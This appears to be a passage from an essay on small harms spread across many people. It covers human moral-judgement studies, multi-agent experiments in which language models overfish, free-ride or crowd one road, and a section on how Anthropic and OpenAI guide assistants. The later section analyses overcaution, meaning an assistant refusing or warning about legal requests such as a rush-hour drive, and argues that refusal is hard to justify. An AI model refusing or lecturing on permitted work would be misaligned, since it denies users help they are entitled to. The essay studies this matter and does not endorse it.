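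They also told children aged 4 to 11 a story about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path. Children were more likely to object if all the other children wanted a stone too. But about four in five of those who heard two such stories gave the same answer to both, so the effect was small.

All these stories involve a threshold. Levine and colleagues leave open whether people also universalize about harms that grow steadily with each act, such as litter. A rush-hour drive adds to harm largely in this way, so the fishing results don't show how people would judge it.

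### Whether these judgements are mistakes

An experiment can show that 44% of people would let John use the hook, but calling either side mistaken requires a moral standard, and philosophers disagree about which one is right. If only expected harm counts, the participants who condemned John were wrong, because they knew he would do no damage. By the same standard, the group members who took the money because they saw almost no chance of saving the mice reasoned correctly. Someone who thinks people should act only on rules that everyone could follow would probably reverse both verdicts.

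Giving thirty-two losers no more weight than four is harder to defend. Many deciders ignored the number of payers even when only they themselves gained, and concern for the poor cannot plausibly justify that, because deciders started with as much as the payers. Such concern might justify ignoring the number when the receiver gained, since the receiver started with 5 points and the payers with 15. In a survey that Schumacher and colleagues cite, about half the respondents would not take £1 from a poor person to give £100 each to any number of rich people.

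Evidence about how people reason can affect a philosophical argument, because philosophers often appeal to what seems obvious about a case. Many people find it obvious that a delay of 0.005 seconds doesn't matter, however many drivers suffer it. If the same people also respond the same way whether four people or thirty-two each lose a noticeable amount, their reaction to the delay is weak evidence that the total doesn't matter. That claim could still be true, but it would need an argument. Similarly, Skjerve and Lavik rely on readers agreeing that the pharmacist should refuse the sale. The split over John's hook suggests that such agreement may be less common than philosophers expect.

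If a group member is certain that somebody else will take the money, refusing it won't save any mice. But if one person or one AI assistant chooses for all eight members, that choice is certain to decide the outcome.

These findings affect how an assistant should word a mention of a small harm. It could tell the user with the nine o'clock appointment that the drive delays each person behind by a moment, that it adds one car to a hundred thousand, or that it takes about thirty minutes from other people in total. All three could be true, but the first two make it easy to overlook how many people lose time, and the third can sound as if one person will wait for half an hour. The assistant can avoid both problems by saying that the drive takes about thirty minutes from other people in total, spread across so many of them that most won't notice.

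## Language models sharing a fishery and a road: how models judge and act

Language models may share the human habit of overlooking harms that are small for each person but affect many people. Most of the evidence comes from games in which several AI agents share a resource they can spoil together, such as a lake or a road. These games show how models act, but there is far less research on how they judge a contribution that seems to change nothing.

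### A lake that doubles every month

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents running on the same model fish a lake for up to twelve months. The agents choose their catches privately each month, then learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons:

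Next month's stock = 2 × (stock − total catch), up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. The stock holds steady if the agents together take half of it each month, which is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons each.

Taking a single extra ton can ruin this lake. Suppose the agents take 51 tons in the first month and 50 in every later month. The stock at the start of each month is then 100, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, so in the seventh month there aren't 50 tons left. The agents can prevent this by fishing less when they see the stock fall, but the necessary cut doubles with every month they wait.

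Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the shared resource. GPT-4o did best across the lake and two similar scenarios, a pasture and a river. Its agents kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5's agents usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. The resource lasted four months longer on average. The added sentence raises the question "What if everyone did that?", which affected many people's judgements about the fishing hook. But it also gives the agent the sustainable limit, which the models were bad at finding themselves. Without discussion, they chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. The improvement may have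 come from the number rather than from imagining what everyone else might do. An experiment that gave agents only the number would help distinguish these explanations.

Newer models still have trouble sharing the lake. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harsher version. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings can't cover that. Five agents need 35 units a round, and a full lake can supply 50. Even so, only 72.5% of runs reached the end with anyone still fishing, and 52.5% did so without an agent starving. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, every run either ended early or lost an agent to starvation. The rules differ too much from those of the 2024 version for these figures to show whether models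 have improved.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in games of up to 120 rounds. Agents that harvested almost exactly the sustainable half in ordinary rounds took nearly everything in a single round, because they divided the whole stock by the number of agents instead of dividing half of it. If one of five agents made this mistake on a full lake, it would take 20 tons instead of 10, and the stock would recover to 80 tons. If all five made it in the same month, nothing would be left.

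Each of these agents takes about a fifth of the catch, so its contribution isn't negligible. The lake scenario mainly tests whether models can foresee the result of their choices and agree on a limit.

### Paying into a common pot

Free riding is easier to see in a public goods game, where each player can keep money or share it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every round. The experimenters multiplied whatever the agents paid into a pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven used the same pot, each token had these effects:

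Return to the agent who paid it: 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens.

Return to the other six together: 6 × 1.6/7 = 1.37 tokens.

An agent loses by paying in, but the group gains. The agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. Average payments varied widely:

| Player | Average payment out of 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
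| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation, and the low payments from o1-mini support that conclusion. But o3-mini paid more when it reasoned for longer, so reasoning can't be the whole cause of free riding.

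Newer models often don't cooperate even without extended reasoning. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, among others, in four games in which a player's own score conflicts with the group's. These models almost always chose the selfish option when they played a single round. Gemini did so whether reasoning was on or off.

The instructions explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and in a single round the selfish option usually scores highest. The result therefore shows that models will follow a selfish instruction, but it is weak evidence about whether they would consider other people without one. It is still relevant to assistants, because a user who asks for the fastest route is giving a similar instruction.

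Under the original rules of the game, the models' average payoff was 7% of the way from universal selfishness to full cooperation. Changing the rules raised it to 80% when players could agree on binding payments to each other, and to 70% when they could delegate their decisions to a mediator that chose for everyone who delegated. A navigation service that plans its drivers' routes together would be a mediator of this kind.

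Models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in games including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once, but the models played repeatedly, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

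Which company trained a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A finding about how one assistant treats a shared resource may therefore not hold for its successor.

### Fifty agents and two roads

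The next experiment uses the road formula from the rush-hour example, T(n) = 20 + 80n/N minutes, but gives commuters two identical roads. Ezaki and colleagues had 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 Mini, choose a road each day for 60 days. If 25 took each road, everyone would travel for 60 minutes. The agents knew the rules and their own travel times on the last five days. They also received one of four daily messages:

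| Daily message | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Many switched each day |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | They stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

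The warning kept agents away from the nearly empty road, so the next day's message recommended the same road and repeated the warning. All ten groups that received the warning settled into this pattern and remained in it when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road travels for 95.2 minutes. It could cut that to 26.4 minutes by switching roads, so selfishness doesn't explain the jam.

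Time the agent would save: 95.2 − 26.4 = 68.8 minutes.

The 46 agents left behind would save 1.6 minutes each, and the 3 already on the other road would lose 1.6 minutes each.

Time the others would save: (46 × 1.6) − (3 × 1.6) = 68.8 minutes.

So switching would help the agent and the group equally, yet few agents switched. In one of the runs with the warning, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion. Those reasons may not reflect how the model made its choices, but they are consistent with how few agents switched.

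Thinking about what everyone else might do helps on the lake because every agent should do the same thing, which is to fish less. On the roads, half the agents should switch and half should stay. An agent that imagines everyone switching will stay where it is, and if the other 49 reason the same way, the other road stays empty.

The effect was weaker in other model families. The warning added about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no group settled as completely on one road. Reasoning had mixed effects. Switching it on lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, but GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged 92 minutes with only the tip. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road.

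Giving agents different messages reduced the congestion. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues warned some agents and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when everyone did. About 70% of agents who saw travel times chose the emptier road, compared with about 4% of those who received the warning. If 30% receive the warning and each group keeps its usual habits, the split is almost even:

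Share choosing the emptier road: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% = 50%.

### People on the same roads

People handled the warning much better. In twelve groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes, whether the group received travel times or the tip with the warning. Choosing roads by coin flip would have given the same result. Some people usually followed the message and others usually avoided the recommended road, so their choices roughly balanced. The comparison with the AI experiments isn't exact, because people earned a bonus for short trips and the human and AI experiments took place at different times.

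In 24 further groups, people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 Mini agents, and everyone received the warning. Each group had 20 members:

| Agents | People | Average trip, agents | Average trip, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last row is close to what the formula predicts if all the agents take one road and all the people take the other:

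Agents: 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes.

People: 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40 minutes.

The five people couldn't have balanced the roads by themselves. They were already using the emptier road most of the time, and only the agents could have reduced the congestion further.

The average for the whole group was 71 minutes, compared with about 96 in groups made up only of agents. But if the 15 agents had been assistants driving for real users, those users would have spent 36 minutes longer on the road than the people who chose for themselves. No one has tested whether this happens outside the game.

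### Nine jobs and two servers

Agents can also waste a resource by leaving it unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent a computing job to finish before a deadline. One of two servers had failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 weren't told that a failed server could recover, and they never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions.

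The researchers then told the agents that a job had succeeded there. At that point nine jobs were left, with one round to go. The recovered server, A, could complete six of them and the other, B, could complete two. If m agents chose A and b chose B, then

Jobs completed = (m or 6, whichever is smaller) + (b or 2, whichever is smaller).

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, but sending all nine to A completes only six. Four of the five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent nearly every request to A. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with about 74% probability, the average would have been 7.4.

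The agents couldn't see each other's choices in that round, so they weren't copying one another. They all ran on the same model and received the same prompt, so each had the same probability of choosing A. When that probability is close to 100%, the whole group makes the same choice.

To test this explanation, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents received different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average. When all nine received the same number, it completed 5.12, fewer than the 6 it completed with no number. Over 24 groups, A received nearly the same share of requests in both cases, 158 of 216 with different numbers and 160 with shared ones, so the difference came from whether agents in the same group made the same choice. Different numbers also helped Gemini but made no significant difference for Claude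 Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

This kind of correlation can make a calculation of expected harm wrong. The butcher's customers decided independently, so their daily total stayed fairly close to its average. If copies of one model did the shopping, they might all buy a chicken on one day and none on the next. Treating their choices as independent would then give the wrong probability that a purchase triggers another order.

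### Whether smarter agents do worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. Groups with more varied models and the ability to learn overloaded the resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more.

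"Intelligence" is a misleading word for what changed. The "more sophisticated" groups differed in how varied they were, whether they learned from results and whether they formed factions, none of which makes the underlying model more capable. All the models, such as GPT-2, were very small by current standards.

The simplest group also had an advantage. Its agents tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. When the resource could serve only one of the seven agents, each tried with a probability of 1/7.

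Chance of overload: 1 − (6/7)⁷ − 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶ ≈ 26%.

The learning agents that formed factions overloaded the same resource 91.5% of the time. But they didn't know its capacity, while the simple agents used a probability that someone had already set correctly for them. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing the capacity at least as much as any danger from sophistication.

Johnson also cites work by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same game. In GovSim, by contrast, only larger models kept the resource from collapsing. The two tasks require different skills. Working out a safe catch limit helps on the lake, and larger models are better at it. Where space is limited, agents need to avoid all making the same choice, and more capable models aren't necessarily better at that.

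### How models judge a small harm

None of these games tests whether a model judges a small contribution to be wrong. The closest evidence concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act. Affonso cites experiments that measured this bias at 45 percentage points in language models and 5 in people, and found that training with human feedback strengthened such biases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists research by Cheung and colleagues in 2025 among the work that found exaggerated biases in complex scenarios.

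It's unclear how this bias would affect a model asked to plan a drive. The model might be too ready to refuse, because planning the drive is an act. It might also be too willing to leave the train unmentioned, because that is an omission.

Agents in Rehm's fishery could propose and vote on laws, including laws that removed a member so the others would have enough fish. Such a law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed at once, and 55% of the time when the removal was delayed until a future crisis and the preview named no one. Rehm attributes the difference to both the timing and the missing name. A harm spread over thousands of drivers has no named victim either, so models may accept it too easily. But removing a member harms that member far more than a delay of a few thousandths of a second harms a driver.

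Models' answers to moral questions are also unstable. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that the answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)." They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral views. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) also found that models became more willing to accept harm for a greater good when they discussed dilemmas in groups of three. A single questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will treat a user's request.

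No published experiment seems to test directly whether models neglect a harm because it is spread thinly across many people. The studies described here also don't measure how often assistants refuse or add a warning when a legal request, such as booking a flight or filling a pool during a drought, does a little harm to many people.

An experiment could start with the rush-hour drive and keep the total delay at 30 minutes while changing how many people share it:

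| People delayed | Delay for each person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.8 seconds |
| 1 million | 0.0018 seconds |

If only the total matters, the model should suggest the train equally often in all three cases. If it suggests the train much less often in the last case, it is either overlooking the total or treating tiny delays as if they don't count. Asking it for the total delay would help show which. A second set of requests could keep each person's delay at one minute and change the number of people from 4 to 32, to test whether models ignore group size as many people do.

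For each request, the researchers would record whether the assistant refused, warned the user, suggested an alternative or simply complied. They would need to repeat the requests with different wording, since small changes can alter the answers. They should also let the assistant plan the trip or make the booking in a realistic test system, because a model's questionnaire answers about what is acceptable may not match what it does when a user asks for help.

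## One model answering millions of requests: what Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

Researchers have hardly studied how assistants treat legal requests that do a little harm to many people, but two leading developers have published how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values the company tries to train into its Claude models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, so these documents are better evidence of what the developers want than of what an assistant will do.

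### The factors Anthropic asks Claude to weigh

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, so Claude has to work out from general considerations whether to help with a drive. Anthropic asks it to take care when it helps people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society." Taking care doesn't have to mean refusing. Claude should weigh the benefits against the possible harm, and Anthropic lists eight factors that affect how much weight the harm deserves. Six of them apply to the user with the nine o'clock appointment as follows:

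| Factor | Planning the rush-hour drive | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | One more car on a busy road very probably delays somebody. | Caution |
| Breadth | The delay can reach thousands of people. | Caution |
| Consent | The people behind never agreed to this car, though they chose a busy road too. | Unclear |
| Severity | Most of them lose far less than a second. | Helping |
| Counterfactual impact | The user can plan the same drive with a map. | Helping |
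| Proximate cause | The user does the driving. | Helping |

The other two factors are how far Claude is responsible for the harm and how vulnerable the people involved are.

Anthropic doesn't say how much each factor counts, so when a harm is broad but would mostly happen anyway, Claude's decision depends on how it weighs them.

In the Sunday drive example, the expected harm of helping to plan the drive is the increase in the chance of the drive multiplied by the total delay to other people. That total already includes the number of people, so a model that also treats breadth as a separate reason for caution counts them twice. If the user would certainly drive anyway, the expected harm is zero however many people the drive delays, but a model that scored each factor and added the scores would still have some reason to refuse.

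Anthropic doesn't always treat the availability of the same help elsewhere as decisive. It wants Claude to hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them without hesitation would be out of character. This is close to an appeal to integrity, which is much more convincing as a reason not to help someone make poison gas than as a reason not to drive to work.

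Anthropic also expects Claude to weigh the downsides of not helping, and says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe.'" It doesn't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, add needless warnings, or lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison suggests a limit on refusing legal requests, since a contractor follows codes adopted by a public authority, and no such code forbids the drive.

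Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone tells it to do. If a user says only "get me there by nine," Claude itself chooses between the car and the train, so it should give more weight to the delay that driving causes other people than it would if the user had asked for a driving route.

### Claude as many hands

Anthropic tells Claude to think of its answers as more like policies than individual choices. Claude can imagine that 1,000 users have sent the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most of them are curious or want to stay safe, and a few may intend harm. Claude should look for the best response to the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that it should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse its help.

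Anthropic proposes that Claude imagine the whole group of people who might send a message, because their intentions differ. In rush-hour traffic, by contrast, the drivers all just want to get to work, and each one adds to the delay. Imagining the group also doesn't change the balance of harm and benefit. If one sender in 1,000 would do an amount of harm H, a single answer has an expected harm of H/1,000, and 1,000 answers have an expected harm of H. The expected benefit grows by the same factor. The exercise helps Claude avoid treating a curious person as a criminal, but it doesn't create a reason to refuse that didn't already apply to a single answer.

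Another passage comes closer to the problem of collective harm. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do this work instead, so Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such attempts. One soldier's refusal may change nothing, but if copies of one model fill thousands of posts, a disposition to refuse has the same effect as thousands of people refusing.

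Anthropic applies this idea only to illegitimate power, and extending it to traffic would ignore large differences. A coup has leaders with a plan, so everyone who helps takes part in a joint project of the kind Kutz describes. A coup can also do severe and permanent damage. The commuters have no common plan, and everything they do is legal.

### OpenAI's limits on acting for society

OpenAI gives its models a narrower role. They follow a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. An assistant may consider OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but it should not act directly on that goal unless someone explicitly instructs it to. It must not enforce morality, and it should refuse a request only if the chain of command requires it to.

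These rules come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance for older models, but both updates also included small edits that OpenAI doesn't describe.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Benefit humanity" among its broad objectives for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is now the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

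OpenAI illustrates the point with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should provide the plan, and it breaks the rules if it begins with ethical questions the user should consider. A tobacco company can do far more harm than a car trip, so it would make little sense for an assistant to help with the plan without comment but require a commuter to justify driving to work.

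The assistant can still mention the train in some cases. OpenAI tells it to assume, unless it has evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness and for the general flourishing of humanity. Someone with that preference might want to know about a train that spares other people thirty minutes. The assumption can't override an instruction, though, so a user who says "just the driving route" should get only that.

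OpenAI also tells assistants that take actions to favour approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Its examples include deleted files and unwanted purchases, but not traffic. If the principle extends to traffic, an assistant could use it to choose between two equally good routes, but using it to replace the drive with a train that takes twenty minutes longer would be a stretch.

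### What changes when one choice covers every request

A provider can't defend its rules in quite the way a single driver can defend a trip. The argument from response policies runs as follows:

1. A provider chooses how its model answers all requests of a kind.
2. That choice affects a great many acts.
3. Many acts together can make an outcome worse even if no single one does.
4. So the provider's choice can make the outcome worse, even if no single answer does.

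If this is right, the premise that the outcome is equally bad either way may be false of the rule behind the answers, even if it is true of each answer. The argument applies most clearly to the people who train the model and write its instructions, because their decision causes all the answers. A model in one conversation doesn't control what its copies say in others, although copies given the same prompt tend to answer alike.

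Showing that a policy makes a difference doesn't show that it does more harm than good. Suppose a million users ask for help with the same kind of rush-hour drive, spread over so many roads and days that each trip has its usual effect on traffic. Driving saves each user twenty minutes compared with the train but delays other people by thirty minutes in total.

| | One drive | One million drives |
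|---|---|---|
| Time the users save | 20 minutes | 20 million minutes |
| Time other people lose | 30 minutes | 30 million minutes |
| Loss divided by gain | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When harm is proportional to the number of acts, scale multiplies the harm and the benefit equally. If a million drives do more harm than good, so does the first one. A provider that objects to the total but not to a single drive is wrong about one of them.

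Scale makes it worthwhile to think harder about the rule. One drive causes a net loss of ten minutes, which is too little to justify a week of investigation. A million drives cause a net loss of 10 million minutes, or about nineteen years, so a provider could reasonably pay someone to study the problem for months.

### Where scale changes the answer

The ratio can change when harm comes in steps. For example, 1,000 anglers might each ask the same assistant whether to take one extra fish from a lake. Each extra fish is worth one meal, but if the anglers take 501 or more extra fish, the stock crashes and the village loses 10,000 meals.

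The no-difference argument works for every angler but fails for the provider, whose assistant advises all 1,000 of them. An angler who knows that the other 999 will each take a fish can be sure that taking one more will provide a meal and do no harm. But if the assistant says yes to everyone and they all follow its advice, the anglers gain 1,000 meals and the village loses 10,000. If it says no to everyone, they gain nothing and lose nothing.

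Much of this contrast disappears if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. An angler who expects all the others to fish now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the crash:

Expected harm of one fish: 1/1,000 × 10,000 meals = 10 meals.

The harm is ten times the gain whether we consider a single angler or the policy. Scale therefore adds a new reason only where people could be confident that their own act wouldn't matter. That includes Budolfson's shoppers, if he is right about the buffers in the meat trade, because a buffer that absorbs the purchase of one chicken won't absorb the purchases of half a city.

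A provider's choice of default can also cause harm through additions that nobody notices individually. If 2,000 households ask an assistant to choose a garden lamp, perhaps no single bright lamp visibly changes the night sky. But if the model recommends bright lamps to all of them, the stars may disappear from view. Kagan and Spiekermann disagree about whether each lamp must have some chance of making a visible difference. The provider can choose a sensible default without settling that dispute, because its choice covers the whole change from a dark sky to a bright one. Similarly, a person who controlled all thousand of the torturers' switches couldn't claim that each one was harmless.

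The best policy may still be to help some people and not others. The village in the lake example would do best if exactly 500 anglers took a fish, since they would gain 500 meals without a crash. Traffic has the same feature. Suppose 375 of a city's 1,000 commuters drive on the example road, which takes them fifty minutes, and each could take a train that needs seventy. The total travel time of these 375 people depends on how many switch:

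| Drivers who switch to the train | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18,750 minutes |
| 60 | 18,438 minutes |
| 375 | 26,250 minutes |

Each of the first drivers to switch to the train saves other people about thirty minutes. As the road empties, each further switch saves less, until it no longer makes up for the twenty minutes that the person loses by taking the train. If the assistant persuaded every driver to switch, the commuters would be worse off overall than when they were all in the queue. A provider that advises a large share of a city's commuters therefore can't just give everybody the advice that is right for one person.

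### Users who would act anyway

A provider controls its model's answers, but it doesn't control what users do next. Refusing avoids only the drives that users then give up.

Suppose that all of the million users drive if the assistant helps. If it refuses, 900,000 plan the same drive with a map, 60,000 ask another assistant and 40,000 take the train. The refusal removes 40,000 drives, not a million:

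Time saved for other people: 40,000 × 30 = 1.2 million minutes.

Refusing also makes users lose time. The 40,000 who take the train lose twenty minutes each, or 0.8 million minutes in all. If planning the drive another way takes two minutes, the other 960,000 users lose 1.92 million minutes. The total loss is 2.72 million minutes, which is 1.52 million more than the refusal saves.

Refusing would save time overall only if more than one user in six gave up the drive. The number of requests doesn't affect that threshold, because it multiplies everything in the calculation. A provider that refuses a billion requests has no better case for refusing than one that refuses a thousand, unless its users are less able to go elsewhere.

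When a harm occurs only past a threshold, a small provider may be able to say truthfully that its policy makes no difference, because enough other people will cause the harm anyway. A dominant provider can't say this. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 anglers use one company's assistant, and the other 600 will each take a fish whatever that company does. The stock crashes even if the assistant refuses all 400. But if the assistant advises 600 anglers and only 400 get their advice elsewhere, a refusal that its users follow prevents the crash.

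If four companies each advise 250 anglers, no company can save the lake's fish stock by refusing alone, because the other 750 anglers would still fish. Each company can use the other companies' customers as an excuse, just as each angler could use the other anglers. But if two companies agree to refuse and their users follow the advice, only 500 anglers fish and the stock survives. The village could achieve the same by setting a limit.

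Replacement also matters less for mild responses. People may switch assistants to get around a refusal, but hardly anyone will switch because of one sentence about a train.

### More concern for society, and who would decide

In March 2026 the researcher Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill argued that AI systems should show more concern for society. One reason to want this is that people already show such concern in their work without being told to. A travel clerk might mention the train, and a delivery driver might avoid the street beside a school at three in the afternoon. If assistants take over these tasks and consider only what the user asked for, many small acts of consideration will stop without anyone having decided that they should. Anthropic similarly worries that AI could remove a check on power that existed only because human helpers could refuse.

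Acting on this concern is sometimes easy. If two routes take equally long and one avoids a quiet street, choosing that one doesn't inconvenience the user, and a provider can bring about the same choice millions of times with one change to the assistant's training.

The main objection is about whose values the assistant would apply. The claim that the drive does more harm than good depends on counting everyone's minutes equally. An assistant that values its user's time at more than one and a half times a stranger's would reach the opposite conclusion. Many people expect some loyalty from someone who works for them, and no calculation can show how much is right. OpenAI is reasonably wary of settling such questions for everyone.

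Strictly speaking, paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. An assistant is paternalistic if it hides the option of driving to the station because walking is healthy. Critics may also call it paternalistic for mentioning that the drive would delay other drivers, but that advice is for other people's benefit. It can still be preachy.

Autonomy is a stronger ground for objecting. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide about things within their own life and purview. A drive that delays other people isn't purely the user's own business, but the law leaves the decision to the user. Telling the user about the delay doesn't take that decision away, though listing the car last might. Calling the slower train simply the "best" option would mislead the user about what "best" means, and Anthropic counts selective emphasis as a form of deception.

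A provider also lacks a mandate to restrict what the law permits. New York can charge drivers because public bodies approved the charge, and voters can remove the politicians who support it. A company that refused to plan rush-hour drives would be restricting people who had no say in the decision. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. The company made some changes where they disagreed. Consulting people is better than guessing, but the respondents can't vote OpenAI out, and their broad agreement with a long set of rules doesn't authorise a particular restriction on driving.

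The size of a provider's audience makes this objection stronger. Anthropic warns that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. Anyone who argues from response policies can't count scale only when it favours intervention, because a provider's mistaken choice can also affect many people.

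But a provider also can't avoid choosing. When a user asks how to get across town, the assistant has to list some option first, and putting the fastest first is also a decision that affects everyone on the road. That order is the easiest to defend, because most people who ask for directions want to arrive quickly. Organisations with better authority to decide can choose a different order, since both developers let the businesses that build on their models adjust many defaults. A city's transport authority could list trains first in its own travel assistant, and residents who dislike that can complain to the city.

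### Four answers to the rush-hour request

The mandate problem counts most heavily against refusing, and the arithmetic does too. Suppose 1,000 users on different roads ask for the drive, and each one who takes the train instead loses twenty minutes and saves other people thirty. Reading a sentence about the train takes five seconds. If the train comes first in the list, reaching the car takes three seconds. After a refusal, planning the drive another way takes two minutes. The number of users who switch in each case is also invented:

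| Response | Users who take the train | Time saved for others | Time lost by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply without comment | 0 | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Plan the drive and mention the train | 30 | 900 minutes | 683 minutes |
| List the train first | 80 | 2,400 minutes | 1,646 minutes |
| Refuse | 40 | 1,200 minutes | 2,720 minutes |

A more informative measure is how many of the 1,000 users would have to switch for a response to save more time than it takes. Mentioning the train requires 9 people to switch, listing it first requires 5, and refusing requires 167. Even if the invented switching rates are badly wrong, refusal is still the hardest of these to justify.

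The last column also counts all lost minutes equally. People who read about the train and choose it have decided that it's worth the extra twenty minutes. Some will prefer a seat and a book to fifty minutes in traffic, so the switch isn't a loss for them. People who take the train because the assistant refused to help them didn't get to make that choice. When the assistant lists the train first, some users will choose it knowing it's slower, and others won't notice that the car is faster.

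This user asked for a driving route, and both developers want their models to do what the user asked. An assistant that opens with the train answers a different question, even though that order looks best in the table. Listing the train first fits a more open request, such as "How do I get there by nine?", as long as the list shows that the car takes fifty minutes and the train seventy.

The assistant should give the driving route the user asked for, then add one sentence about how long the train takes and how much the drive delays other people. The user can then decide how to travel. Someone who makes the trip 200 days a year would spend about seventeen minutes a year reading that sentence, so once the user has said they prefer to drive, the assistant should remember that and stop mentioning the train.
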